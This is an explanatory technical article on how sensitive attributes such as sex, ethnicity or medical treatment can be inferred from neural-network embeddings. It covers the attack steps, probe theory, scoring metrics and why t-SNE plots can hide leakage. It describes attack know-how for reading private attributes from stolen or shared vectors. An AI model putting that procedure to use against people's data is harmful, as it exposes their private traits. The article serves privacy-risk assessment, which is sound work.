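# Why Sensitive Attributes Can Be Read from Learned Embeddings, and What t-SNE Plots Say About the Risk

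## Embeddings, sensitive attributes and the attack that connects them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network produces for one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a medical scan. The network, or the part of a larger network, that produces the embedding is called an encoder. Similar inputs get similar embeddings, so a computer can search or sort the inputs by comparing these numbers. Companies, hospitals and researchers therefore store and exchange embeddings, often assuming that they reveal less than the original data.

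Embeddings tend to reveal facts that nobody trained the encoder to predict, such as a person's sex or ethnicity, who wrote a text, or a past medical treatment. A sensitive attribute is a property of the person or input that the embedding was not meant to reveal. An attribute inference attack predicts such an attribute from an embedding, usually with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories.

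### From a face to 512 numbers

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for training face encoders that researchers still use. The encoder takes a photograph cropped to 112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and turns these 37,632 numbers into 512.

During training, an extra layer on top of the encoder identifies the person in each photograph from about 85,000 people in one of the training sets. This layer holds one direction in the 512-dimensional space for each person. Training adjusts the encoder until a photograph's embedding points much closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's. Engineers then discard this layer and keep the encoder, which also works on people who were not in the training set. To check whether two photographs show the same person, a system computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings (1 if they point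 the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) and accepts the match if the cosine is above some threshold.

None of the 512 positions in an ArcFace embedding is assigned to sex, age or any other attribute. Yet in *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on embeddings from one face dataset, and it identified gender with about 96% accuracy, weighting women and men equally, on different people from another dataset.

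### Where embeddings stand in for the data

Face recognition systems keep one embedding, called a template, per enrolled person. Anyone who steals or receives a copy of the templates can try to read attributes from them. Central storage lets a single theft expose more people. The European Data Protection Board, the joint board of the EU's privacy regulators, considered an airport design in which the operator holds all passengers' encrypted templates, typically for 48 hours, and warned that a breach could give an intruder access to the whole set (EDPB, 2024).

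Text embeddings are mostly stored in vector databases. A company converts its documents into embeddings and stores them there. When a user asks a question, the software embeds it, finds the nearest stored vectors and fetches the matching records (*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, 2026). According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), such databases now mediate access to medical notes, financial records and legal exhibits. The security firm UpGuard surveyed 406 instances of one product, Chroma, that anyone could reach without a password. Most held little more than experiments, but a few seemed to hold real data. An intruder who gets the records along with the vectors has no need to infer anything, so attribute inference matters where the vectors travel without the records.

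Medical researchers release embeddings on purpose, usually to save storage and computation. In *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023) published a vector of 4,096 numbers for each of more than 370,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, so that others could train diagnostic classifiers without specialised hardware. Only credentialed users who sign an agreement may download the vectors. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that hospitals increasingly share embeddings in place of images, which makes the privacy of the vectors a separate question.

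The last setting is a model split between a phone and a server. The phone runs the first layers on the input x and sends the resulting intermediate vector z to the server, which runs the remaining layers. Large language models are a natural candidate because most devices cannot run a whole one, and *What Does the Server See?* (2026) studies this arrangement. It is appealing for privacy because the raw text or photograph never leaves the phone. But here the possible attacker is the server, which receives every z in normal operation.

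### The attack, step by step

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) gives the attack in four lines of pseudo-code, and later work has followed the same outline.

1. Collect auxiliary data, meaning inputs for which the attacker already knows the attribute: face photographs labelled by ethnicity, say. These need not come from the same dataset as the target. They need not be numerous either. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, concentrated on attackers with only 10 to 50 labelled examples per category.
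2. Embed the auxiliary data. For this the attacker needs the encoder that produced the target embeddings, either as a copy or as a service that returns an embedding for any input sent to it. Vectors from a different encoder will not do as they stand, because the same position means something else in each network.
3. Train a classifier on the resulting pairs of embedding and attribute. This takes ordinary software and little computing power, since the encoder has already done the heavy work.
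4. Apply the classifier to the target embedding. Only now does the attacker need the stolen, shared or intercepted vector. The original photograph or scan is never required, and neither is the person's name.

An attacker who already knows the attribute for some of the people in the release can skip the second step. He et al. describe a realistic case in which a custodian releases chest X-ray embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The release is not meant to show whether a patient had a chest tube, a drain inserted through the chest wall, which would disclose an invasive treatment. A hospital taking part in the project could look up which of its own patients had a tube, train a model on their embeddings, and then predict the tube for everyone else's patients.

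Song and Shmatikov tried the full procedure on a small network trained only to tell women from men in face photographs. Gender and race were almost unrelated in that dataset, so knowing a person's gender would barely help in guessing their race. The attack classifier named the correct race for 62.2% of the test faces, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Recent encoders can leak much more. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' sex from brain scan embeddings produced by five publicly available encoders, none of them trained for that task. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy (explained below) of 50%. Across two patient collections, their classifier reached 90.9% and 95.5% with the leakiest encoder, and 67.7% and 69.5% with the least leaky. The risk therefore depends heavily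 on the encoder and cannot be judged from the kind of data alone.

Attribute inference is easy to confuse with two related attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the encoder's training data. In inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the input itself, such as the words of a message, from its embedding. Attribute inference can succeed without either, and it works on people whose data was not used to train the encoder.

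### Linear probes and what they can find

The simplest classifier for the third step is a linear probe: a linear classifier trained on embeddings while the encoder stays fixed. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the probe has weights 2 and −1 and constant −1. A person at (0.8, 0.3) scores 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, which is positive, so the probe predicts "female". A person at (0.4, 0.5) scores 0.8 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.7, which is negative, so it predicts "male". For a face embedding, the probe has to learn 512 weights and one constant.

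The probe divides the space with a flat boundary. Two groups are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts them entirely on opposite sides. For example, if each embedding is a single number, with men at 1, 2 and 3 and women at 4, 5 and 6, a cut at 3.5 separates them. If the third man were at 4.5 instead, no cut would get everyone right, though a cut at 3 would still get five of the six. The attribute would no longer be linearly separable, but it may well be linearly recoverable, which means that a linear probe can predict it, on examples it was not trained on, better than anyone could without the embedding. Recoverability is what matters for privacy, because an attacker who is right five times in six has learned a good deal.

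Testing on new examples is essential because perfect separation of the training examples can be meaningless. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up. One of the brain-scan collections has 523 usable scans and one of the encoders produces 2,048 numbers per scan, so a linear classifier could fit those scans perfectly even if the labels were random. Bajar and colleagues, who used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) instead of a linear probe, therefore tested only on patients whose scans had all been kept out of training. Holding out individual scans would not have been enough, since scans of the same patient tend to be very similar and the classifier could have recognised the patient.

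Someone may be able to recover a sensitive attribute from an embedding even when a linear classifier predicts it poorly. Öztürk and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from ArcFace embeddings of one face collection and tested them on another. A linear classifier reached 65.1% balanced accuracy, while a neural network with four hidden layers, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 95.8%.

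### Scoring the attacker

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, and it misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. He et al. used 19,237 chest X-rays, of which 1,423 show a chest tube. Someone who always answers "no tube" without seeing an embedding is right for the other 17,814, or 92.6%. This is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

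An attack that found 1,000 of the 1,423 tubes and raised a false alarm on 2,000 of the X-rays without one would be right in 16,814 cases, an accuracy of 87.4%. That is below the baseline, although the attack clearly extracts some information. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each group. The attack classifies 70.3% of the tube patients and 88.8% of the others correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 79.5%. Always answering "no tube" gets 0% and 100%, which averages to 50%. With four equally weighted groups, as in the ethnicity labels that Öztürk and colleagues used, a constant answer gets 25%.

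Both measures depend on where the attacker sets the threshold between "tube" and "no tube", but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that the attacker's score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two patients with tubes get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without tubes get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with a tube scores higher in five of the six pairs of one patient with a tube and one without, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to the attribute gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, however rare the attribute is.

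None of these numbers is the chance that a guess about a particular person is correct. In the imaginary attack, the attacker guesses "tube" for 3,000 patients, but only 1,000 of them have one, so two in three of those guesses are wrong. Each of these patients still has a one-in-three chance of having a tube, up from about 7% before the attack. Whether that counts as serious harm depends on what the attacker does with a list of likely cases, which no single score measures. Scores from different studies also need to be compared with care, because Song and Shmatikov's 62.2% is plain accuracy over several categories, while the brain-scan figures are balanced accuracies over two.

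### Judging a leak before it happens

The holder of the embeddings usually most needs to know the risk, because they must decide whether to release the embeddings, restrict access to them, or apply a remedy such as concept erasure, which transforms finished embeddings to hide a chosen attribute. The holder can run the attack and measure how well it works. This requires labels for the attribute, a classifier, and a fair comparison with what an outsider could have guessed without the embeddings. The ArcFace figures show how much the result depends on the classifier.

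A t-SNE plot is much quicker to produce than an attack. t-SNE places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near, and the holder of the embeddings can then colour each point by the sensitive attribute. A 2021 comparison of two encoders used such plots. Two separate clouds of colour look like proof of a leak, while one mixed cloud looks like safety. How should the holder judge the leak for a given embedding and attribute, and is the plot enough?

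## Why the attribute is in the embedding and why a linear classifier finds it

Someone who knows how a sensitive attribute gets into an embedding can often tell which attributes are at risk before running an attack. This section explains why information about the attribute survives training even though the training objective does not include it, and why a linear probe can often find it even though the encoder transforms its input in complicated, nonlinear ways.

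### Overlearning

In 2019 Song and Shmatikov introduced the term "overlearning" for when a network trained on one task also learns to recognise things outside it. They trained a network on a task, froze it, and attacked the output of its last hidden layer. One would most expect irrelevant detail to be gone by that layer, since it is the closest to the final prediction.

In the experiment where a gender classifier's embeddings revealed race, the association between the two labels was 0.035 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one. The dataset held about 23,000 photographs, shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels, and the network was small even for its time, ending in 64 numbers per face. The attacker had labelled examples equal to half the training set and used a neural network with two hidden layers. The same procedure worked on other kinds of data too:

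| Data | Task the network learned | Attribute attacked | Most common answer | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (UTKFace) | gender | race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | gender | which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | indoor or outdoor | which of 365 scene types | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Tweets | author's age | which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Yelp reviews | review score | which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
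| Health records | mortality index above zero | age band | 16.0% | 32.5% |

Some of these pairs are less independent than gender and race. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender, and each scene type is either indoor or outdoor, so a network that has learned the task has already narrowed down the possible people or scene types. But this only about doubles the chance of guessing correctly at random, to roughly 3%, and the attacks did ten times better than that.

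Song and Shmatikov then trained the gender network on faces of a single race, used it to embed faces of four races, and attacked as before. The attack's accuracy was 61.95% when the training faces were all White, 61.99% when they were all Black, 60.85% when they were all Asian and 60.81% when they were all Indian, only slightly below the original 62.18%. A developer therefore cannot count on preventing a leak by using training data in which the attribute doesn't vary.

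Song and Shmatikov's explanation in "Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" is that the features a network needs for one task also serve others. They compared a network trained on gender with one trained on race and found that the lower layers, which pick up simple visual patterns, became very similar early in training. They also reused the gender network as the starting point for a race classifier. With new labelled data amounting to 2% of the original set, it beat a classifier trained from scratch by 4.7 percentage points. The gain was 7.0 points for identity in FaceScrub, but there was none for age in the health records. They conjectured that varied training data makes the effect stronger, because a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people. The accuracy figures alone do not show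 how much the network learned about race and how much information about race it simply passed on from the photograph.

### Training does not push irrelevant information out

Letting information about an attribute through the encoder is enough to leak it. Suppose a gender classifier produces an embedding of two numbers, z₁ encoding gender and z₂ encoding race, and its final layer computes the score 3z₁ + 0z₂. When the classifier gets a face wrong, training sends back a correction to each number in proportion to its weight, so z₂ gets none. Any part of the encoder that affects only z₂ therefore doesn't change, and race stays in the embedding. Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would make z₂ smaller, but an attacker's classifier can compensate with a larger weight.

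*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests this on networks that predict a label through human-named concepts. The training objective did not reward keeping information irrelevant to the task, but several designs kept it, and some kept more of it than an ordinary network did. Only the design trained with an explicit penalty on this information removed it consistently.

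A network can also stop using a feature but still encode it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them, after it had stopped reporting one feature. Restoring a single constant in the output layer partly brought the feature back, because its signal was just below the threshold at which the output responds. When training could also change the compressed representation, restoring the constant worked less well, but more flexible predictors still found traces of the feature. So a developer cannot conclude from a model's outputs that its embeddings no longer contain an attribute.

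### Neural collapse and the groups it hides

There is a serious argument on the other side. If a classifier trains for long enough, its embeddings tend towards a state known as neural collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines it by three conditions:

1. Every example's embedding equals the mean of its class, zᵢ = μ_c for every example i in class c.
2. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Two classes sit at opposite points, and three form an equilateral triangle.
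3. The final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.

Under full collapse, a gender classifier would map every woman to one point and every man to another. An attacker would learn the person's gender from an embedding and nothing else. When the classes are equally large, this collapse minimises cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which is higher the less probability the network gives to the right answer. In practice, according to *Neural Collapse by Design*, standard training does not enforce it.

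An embedding that has nearly collapsed can still reveal a sensitive attribute. In an embedding with a single number, men might lie near −10 and women near +10, with women of one ethnic group around 10.02 and women of another around 9.98, each with a spread of 0.005. A plot of everyone would show two dots, because the distance between the genders is 500 times the distance between the groups. Yet a cut at 10 would separate the two groups of women almost perfectly. Near-collapse means that the spread within each class is small relative to the distance between classes, but an attacker's success depends on how that remaining spread is organised.

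Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, showed that it can be very well organised. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a common image network, ResNet-18, on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training set, and confirmed that the embeddings were collapsing into five clusters as expected. Then they tried to recover the ten original classes, which the network had never seen as labels:

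1. They took the embeddings of one merged class and used t-SNE to place them on a plane.
2. They ran an algorithm that divides points into a given number of clusters, and asked it for two.
3. After doing this for all five merged classes, they treated the ten clusters as if they were labels and trained a linear probe on the embeddings to predict them.
4. They tested the probe on new photographs with the true ten labels.

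The probe was more than 93% accurate, about as good as the same network trained on all ten labels. The procedure needs the number of hidden classes, and the researchers matched clusters to class names in whichever way scored best, but they used no other information about the original labels. An attacker with such an embedding would need only enough labelled examples to name the clusters. The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

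However, the hidden groups must differ in the input. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes grouped into 20 natural families. When Yang and colleagues trained with the families as labels, the embeddings mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though bicycles and motorcycles stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within each group separated much better. They also proved, for a small network and artificial data, that two well-separated groups of inputs keep separate embeddings even if they share a label.

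Attributes with a strong visible effect on the input are therefore the most likely to survive in the embedding. Sex, for example, changes a face or a chest X-ray in many places at once, while blood type does not, and an encoder cannot add information that its input lacks. Architecture also matters, since the hidden classes appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG. Researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to examples outside the training set, which matters for privacy because attacks usually target people whose data was not used to train the encoder.

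### Objectives that keep neighbours together

Many of the encoders whose embeddings people store and share today are trained to draw as many distinctions as possible, whereas a gender classifier has to draw only one. Contrastive learning trains an encoder on matching pairs, such as a photograph and its caption or two crops of the same photograph. It moves the embeddings of a matching pair together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

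To pick the right caption out of 1,000, an encoder needs about ten independent yes-or-no distinctions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Encoding whether a picture shows a man or a woman lowers the loss because it rules out many captions about people, and encoding age, clothing and surroundings helps in the same way. An encoder trained to match two crops of one face can use anything the crops share, which usually includes skin tone and sex. The encoder can learn these attributes without anyone specifying them, because each one helps to tell one input from another.

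Image search also works only if similar images have nearby embeddings. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* that this property alone exposes the content of the images, even if no one reconstructs the pixels. They attacked embeddings from four image encoders, Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP, without access to the encoders' internals. The attacker used a set of images embedded by both encoders to map the stolen embeddings into their own encoder's space, then looked up the nearest descriptive tags.

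The attacker seldom retrieved exactly the right tags. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and wrong tags, stayed below 0.25. It rose to as much as 0.8 when Chen and colleagues also accepted any of a tag's 50 nearest neighbours. The correct answers for that figure were the tags the attacker would have retrieved with their own embedding of the same image. Scores were substantially lower when the correct answers were tags taken from human captions. A language model then turned the retrieved tags into captions, which shared a good deal of wording with reference captions.

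They also report a caption score above 20 out of 100 from a single image embedded in both spaces, and they read this as a leak. That reading is doubtful, because a linear map fitted to one pair sends every embedding to a multiple of the same vector, so the attacker retrieves the same tags for every picture. The score is better understood as the overlap between any two captions. The evidence for a leak is the score of close to 50 with 10,000 images.

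These experiments concern the content of everyday photographs, but contrastive encoders also keep personal attributes. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined encoders trained to match X-rays with text, and classifiers could detect patients' sensitive attributes from the embeddings. A contrastive objective does not determine how much an encoder leaks. Among the five brain-scan encoders that Bajar and colleagues attacked was 3D-Neuro-SimCLR, which was trained with a contrastive method. The attack predicted sex from its embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 70.1% and 77.9% on the two patient collections, the second-lowest result on both.

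They also tried to recognise which scans came from the same patient, and the encoders ranked in a different order, so an encoder that makes patients harder to recognise may still reveal their sex.

### Present is not the same as linear

The arguments so far explain why some classifier can find the attribute, but not why a linear one can. Suppose one group's embeddings form a ball around the origin and another group's form a shell around the ball. A classifier that measures distance from the origin separates them perfectly, but a flat boundary does little better than chance. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) makes this distinction exact by defining two properties. An attribute is probe-recoverable if some classifier predicts it better than chance. An attribute shows structured leakage at level r if its correlation with the embedding's position along some direction v is at least r in absolute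 value. In the ball-and-shell example, group membership is probe-recoverable but doesn't correlate with position along any direction.

The best-developed explanation for why so many attributes lie along a direction comes from identifiability theory, the study of when a learner must recover the true variables behind its data.

### Why an optimal classifier undoes the world's nonlinearity

The theory assumes that an unknown and possibly very complicated function g generates each input x from hidden variables z, so x = g(z). If x is a photograph, z might include the shape of a face, its age and the lighting. The encoder f turns x into an embedding, so the embedding is h(z) = f(g(z)). Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under certain conditions, training an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy produces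 an encoder for which h is linear.

The proof rests on a short calculation, which Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, set out for a more general case. Suppose the true probabilities of the class labels depend on z in a log-linear way. That means that for any two classes a and b,

log [p(a | z) / p(b | z)] = (w_a − w_b) · z

where w_a and w_b are fixed lists of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The classifier's own probabilities have the same form by construction, because its final layer is linear:

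log [q(a | z) / q(b | z)] = (u_a − u_b) · h(z)

Cross-entropy is at its lowest when q equals p for every input. The two right-hand sides must then be equal too, for every pair of classes:

(u_a − u_b) · h(z) = (w_a − w_b) · z

This is a set of linear equations with h(z) as the unknown. If the classes are varied enough to give as many independent equations as the embedding has dimensions, the only solution is h(z) = Az for some fixed matrix A. The encoder has to undo any nonlinearity in g because the final layer is linear.

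A linear probe can recover a hidden variable even when the embedding mixes it linearly with others. Suppose z₁ runs from typically male to typically female facial features, z₂ measures age, and the encoder produces h₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₁ + z₂. Neither coordinate gives z₁ alone, but h₁ − h₂ = z₁. A probe with weights 1 and −1 therefore recovers z₁, and a few labelled examples are enough to find those weights.

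The conditions behind the result are strong:

1. No two settings of the hidden variables may produce the same input. The photograph must contain everything in z.
2. The labels must depend on z in the log-linear way. Reizinger and colleagues obtain this by placing z on a sphere, with the examples of each class scattered evenly, and equally tightly, around a centre for that class.
3. The classes must be numerous and spread out enough to involve every variable that the theorem is meant to recover.
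4. Training must reach the best possible value of the loss, as if on unlimited data.
5. The embedding must have at least as many dimensions as there are variables that matter for the labels.

Zhou and Klindt tested the last condition by simulating data with eight relevant variables and training encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 outputs. With eight or more outputs, linear encoders reached almost the lowest possible loss. With fewer, nonlinear encoders did better. Real networks may well fail this condition too. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out in *From superposition to sparse codes* that the world probably has far more variables than an embedding has dimensions.

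Real encoders nevertheless behave more linearly than one might expect. Klindt and colleagues embedded a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and found that adding the first two embeddings gave roughly the third. The pattern held across ten such examples, but not when they added the raw pixels instead. Reizinger and colleagues found that linear probes could decode stand-ins for hidden variables from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used stand-ins because nobody knows the true variables.

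Earlier work had proved similar theorems for contrastive learning. Reizinger and colleagues derived their result from a training method that treats every training image as its own class, with ordinary classification as a special case. This helps explain the neighbourhood-preserving encoders, because the more an objective requires the encoder to distinguish, the more variables the theorem covers.

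Language models need a separate argument, since words are discrete and a sentence rarely reveals everything about the person who wrote it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, each with a limited number of values, generate both the text so far and the next word. They prove that a model trained to predict the next word ends up with a representation close to

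f(x) = A · [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log-probability, given the text x, of every possible combination c of concept values, and A and b are fixed. The writer's sex would be one such concept if it affects which words come next. The approximation requires that the text and the next word together almost determine the concepts, and that changing the next word shifts the concepts' probabilities only slightly. There is also a difficulty with size. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while a representation has perhaps a few thousand numbers, so A has to compress heavily. The formula by itself does not guarantee that a linear probe can get each concept back out.

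### How the direction forms during training

These theorems describe the end of perfect training, which no real network reaches. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out the whole course of training for a simple case. Their data has two yes-or-no concepts, shape and colour, which together make four groups. The relevance to privacy is easier to see if we replace shape and colour with sex and age. The groups are then young men, young women, old men and old women.

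The quantity α measures how far a concept behaves like a single direction. For sex, α is the cosine of the angle between two differences in mean embedding, young women minus young men and old women minus old men. If young men have their mean at (0, 0), young women at (2, 0), old men at (0, 3) and old women at (2, 3), both differences are (2, 0), so α is 1 and sex has the same direction in both age groups. If the mean for old women were at (1.2, 4.6) instead, the difference among the old would be (1.2, 1.6) and α would fall to 0.6.

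α matters to an attacker because auxiliary data often comes from a different population than the target. Suppose the attacker trains a probe on young people and uses it on old people, after moving the cut to the midpoint between the old men and old women. For roughly bell-shaped groups, Yang, Saxe and Latham show that the error rate is about Φ(−kα), where k is half the distance between the two group means divided by the groups' spread along the probe's direction, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With k = 2, the probe misclassifies 2.3% of old people if α is 1, 11.5% if α is 0.6, and half of them if α is 0.

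In a linear network with one hidden layer, α ends up at a value that depends only on the data:

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

ν_x is the strength of the interaction between sex and age in the inputs, meaning how much the sex difference changes with age, divided by the strength of the sex difference that both ages share. ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6, and if either is zero, α is 1. Targets that consist only of the person's sex have no interaction, so a network trained on them learns the same sex direction for both ages, even if the sex difference in the inputs changes with age.

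More hidden layers raise α in the last layer when the targets are cleaner than the inputs. If α is 0.2 in the raw inputs and 0.8 in the targets, their formula gives a final α of 0.57 in the last layer of a network with one hidden layer and 0.74 in one with five. With small starting weights, α can also climb close to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value. The researchers found that these predictions held qualitatively in small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes.

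The nonlinear steps inside a network, however, can make an attribute shift the embedding differently in different groups. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that being a woman adds 1 to each of two positions in the embedding. Among the young, the mean moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5), and ReLU changes neither point. Among the old, it moves from (−1, 0.5) to (0, 1.5), and ReLU changes the first point to (0, 0.5). The difference between women and men is then still (1, 1) among the young but (0, 1) among the old, and α falls from 1 to 0.71.

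Yang, Saxe and Latham proved that this holds generally for very wide networks of the kind they studied. For ReLU, its variant leaky ReLU and a smooth S-shaped function, the nonlinearity multiplies α by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can weaken the linear structure but not strengthen it. They then switched off the nonlinearity just before the layer they probed in Gemma 4, an open language model. This raised α for all 18 concepts they tested, each a translation between two languages, such as "man" and "hombre", but probe accuracy on new examples rose by only about one percentage point on average.

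### Attributes the objective never used

Sensitive attributes are by definition ones that nobody trained the encoder to predict, and this is where the theory gives the least help. The theorem of Zhou and Klindt has an extra term that the short calculation above leaves out:

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

The part Az is linear and contains the combinations of variables that affect the labels. The part ν(z), which is unrelated to the ratios ν_x and ν_y, lies in directions that the final layer ignores, so the loss does not constrain it. An attribute that does not affect the labels may be encoded there linearly, nonlinearly, or not at all.

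A gender classifier has two classes, which give one independent equation, so the theorem covers only the gender direction. The gender classifier from which Song and Shmatikov inferred race had 64 dimensions in its last hidden layer, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the other 63. They also did not show that race was linearly encoded in that layer, because their attack used a neural network.

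In the linear network of Yang, Saxe and Latham, a concept's strength grows during training at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. If sex plays no part in the targets, the rate is zero, and the embedding keeps whatever sex difference the random starting weights passed on from the input. In a wide network, α would also stay close to its value in the raw data. On this account, an unused attribute is about as linear in the embedding as it was in the input, which for photographs may not be very linear. The result assumes that the network has no nonlinearities and that training does not shrink the encoder's weights. Yang, Saxe and Latham could not extend the theory to deep nonlinear networks.

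Face recognition lies between the two extremes. ArcFace learns to tell tens of thousands of people apart, and sex is useful for that, but the linear classifier that Öztürk and colleagues trained on ArcFace embeddings predicted gender far less well than their neural network did. Several of the theorem's conditions could be failing here. Faces may differ in more than 512 relevant ways, which would force the encoder to represent some of them nonlinearly. ArcFace also adds a margin between people to the cross-entropy loss, and the linear classifier had to transfer from one face collection to another. The experiment does not show which of these is responsible.

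## Estimating the attacker's accuracy from distances between groups

A holder who has the embeddings and the attribute labels can estimate how accurate an attack would be before training any classifier. The two most important measurements are the group centre, which is the mean embedding of the people who share an attribute value, and the spread, which is how far their embeddings vary around that mean.

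### Distance in units of spread

Suppose the embedding is a single number. Men's values follow a bell curve around 0 and women's follow one around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and there are as many women as men. The best rule is to cut halfway, at 1.5, because on each side of the cut the nearer group is the more likely one. The rule gets a man wrong only if he lies more than 1.5 standard deviations above his group's centre, which happens to 6.7% of men. The same share of women fall below the cut, so the accuracy is 93.3%. In general,

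best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where d is the distance between the centres divided by the spread, and Φ is the bell-curve share used earlier. If d is 0 the attacker can only toss a coin. A d of 1 gives 69.1% and a d of 2 gives 84.1%.

The formula also holds in many dimensions if both groups are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) and vary by the same amount in the same directions. A linear attacker scores each embedding by its position along a line through the space. The ratio of gap to spread depends on the line, and d is the largest such ratio. No classifier can beat Φ(d/2) on such groups, so a neural network has no advantage over a linear probe. If one group is larger than the other, Φ(d/2) is the balanced accuracy of a cut halfway between the centres.

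The best line does not always join the two centres. Suppose z₂ measures only the lighting in a photograph, with a standard deviation of 1, while z₁ is the same lighting value plus 1 for women and 0 for men, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The centres differ only in z₁. The gap along z₁ is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.02, so an attacker who uses z₁ alone is right 69% of the time. An attacker who uses z₁ − z₂ cancels the lighting, which keeps the gap at 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, so d is 5 and the accuracy is 99.4%. For the best line, d² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the centres and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how the coordinates vary together within a group.

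### A strong signal made of 512 weak ones

For example, an embedding could have 512 coordinates, the length of an ArcFace vector, that vary independently within each group with a variance of 1. If the two groups' centres are 0.2 apart on each coordinate, an attacker who sees one coordinate has an accuracy of 54.0% (d = 0.2). With two coordinates, the accuracy is 55.6% (d = 0.28), so a scatter plot of any pair would look like a single cloud.

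If the attacker adds up all 512 coordinates, the gap between the groups' average totals is 512 × 0.2 = 102.4. The standard deviation of a total is only √512 = 22.6, because independent variations partly cancel. The ratio is 4.53, which gives an accuracy of Φ(4.53/2) = 98.8%. The ratio also equals the distance between the groups' centres, √(512 × 0.04) = 4.53.

Shortening the vector is therefore a weak defence. With 128 of the 512 coordinates, d is 2.26 and the attacker is still right 87% of the time. Real embeddings may lose even less, because their coordinates repeat much of the same information. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky found in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* that a classifier using only about 200 of the 2,048 numbers produced by the image network ResNet50 did about as well as one using all of them.

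Two people from different groups are barely farther apart than two people from the same group. The typical distance is √(2 × 512) = 32.0 within a group and √(1,024 + 20.48) = 32.3 between groups. Distances also vary by about 1 in either direction from pair to pair, which is much more than the 0.3 gap. t-SNE works from pairwise distances, so it could easily draw the two groups as one cloud.

The silhouette score turns the comparison into a number. For one person, let a be the mean distance to the others in their own group and b the mean distance to the nearest other group. Then

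silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole set is the average over everyone. Here it is (32.3 − 32.0)/32.3, or about 0.01, which most readers would take to mean that the groups overlap completely. If the whole difference lay in one coordinate, with the centres 4.53 apart and no other coordinates, the average silhouette would be about 0.73. The best attack would have exactly the same accuracy, 98.8%.

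The sign of each person's silhouette is more informative than the average silhouette. When the groups are large and equally spread, a person has a positive silhouette exactly when they are nearer to their own group's centre. In the 512-coordinate example, almost 99% of people therefore have a positive silhouette, even if it is tiny.

### What a few labelled examples are worth

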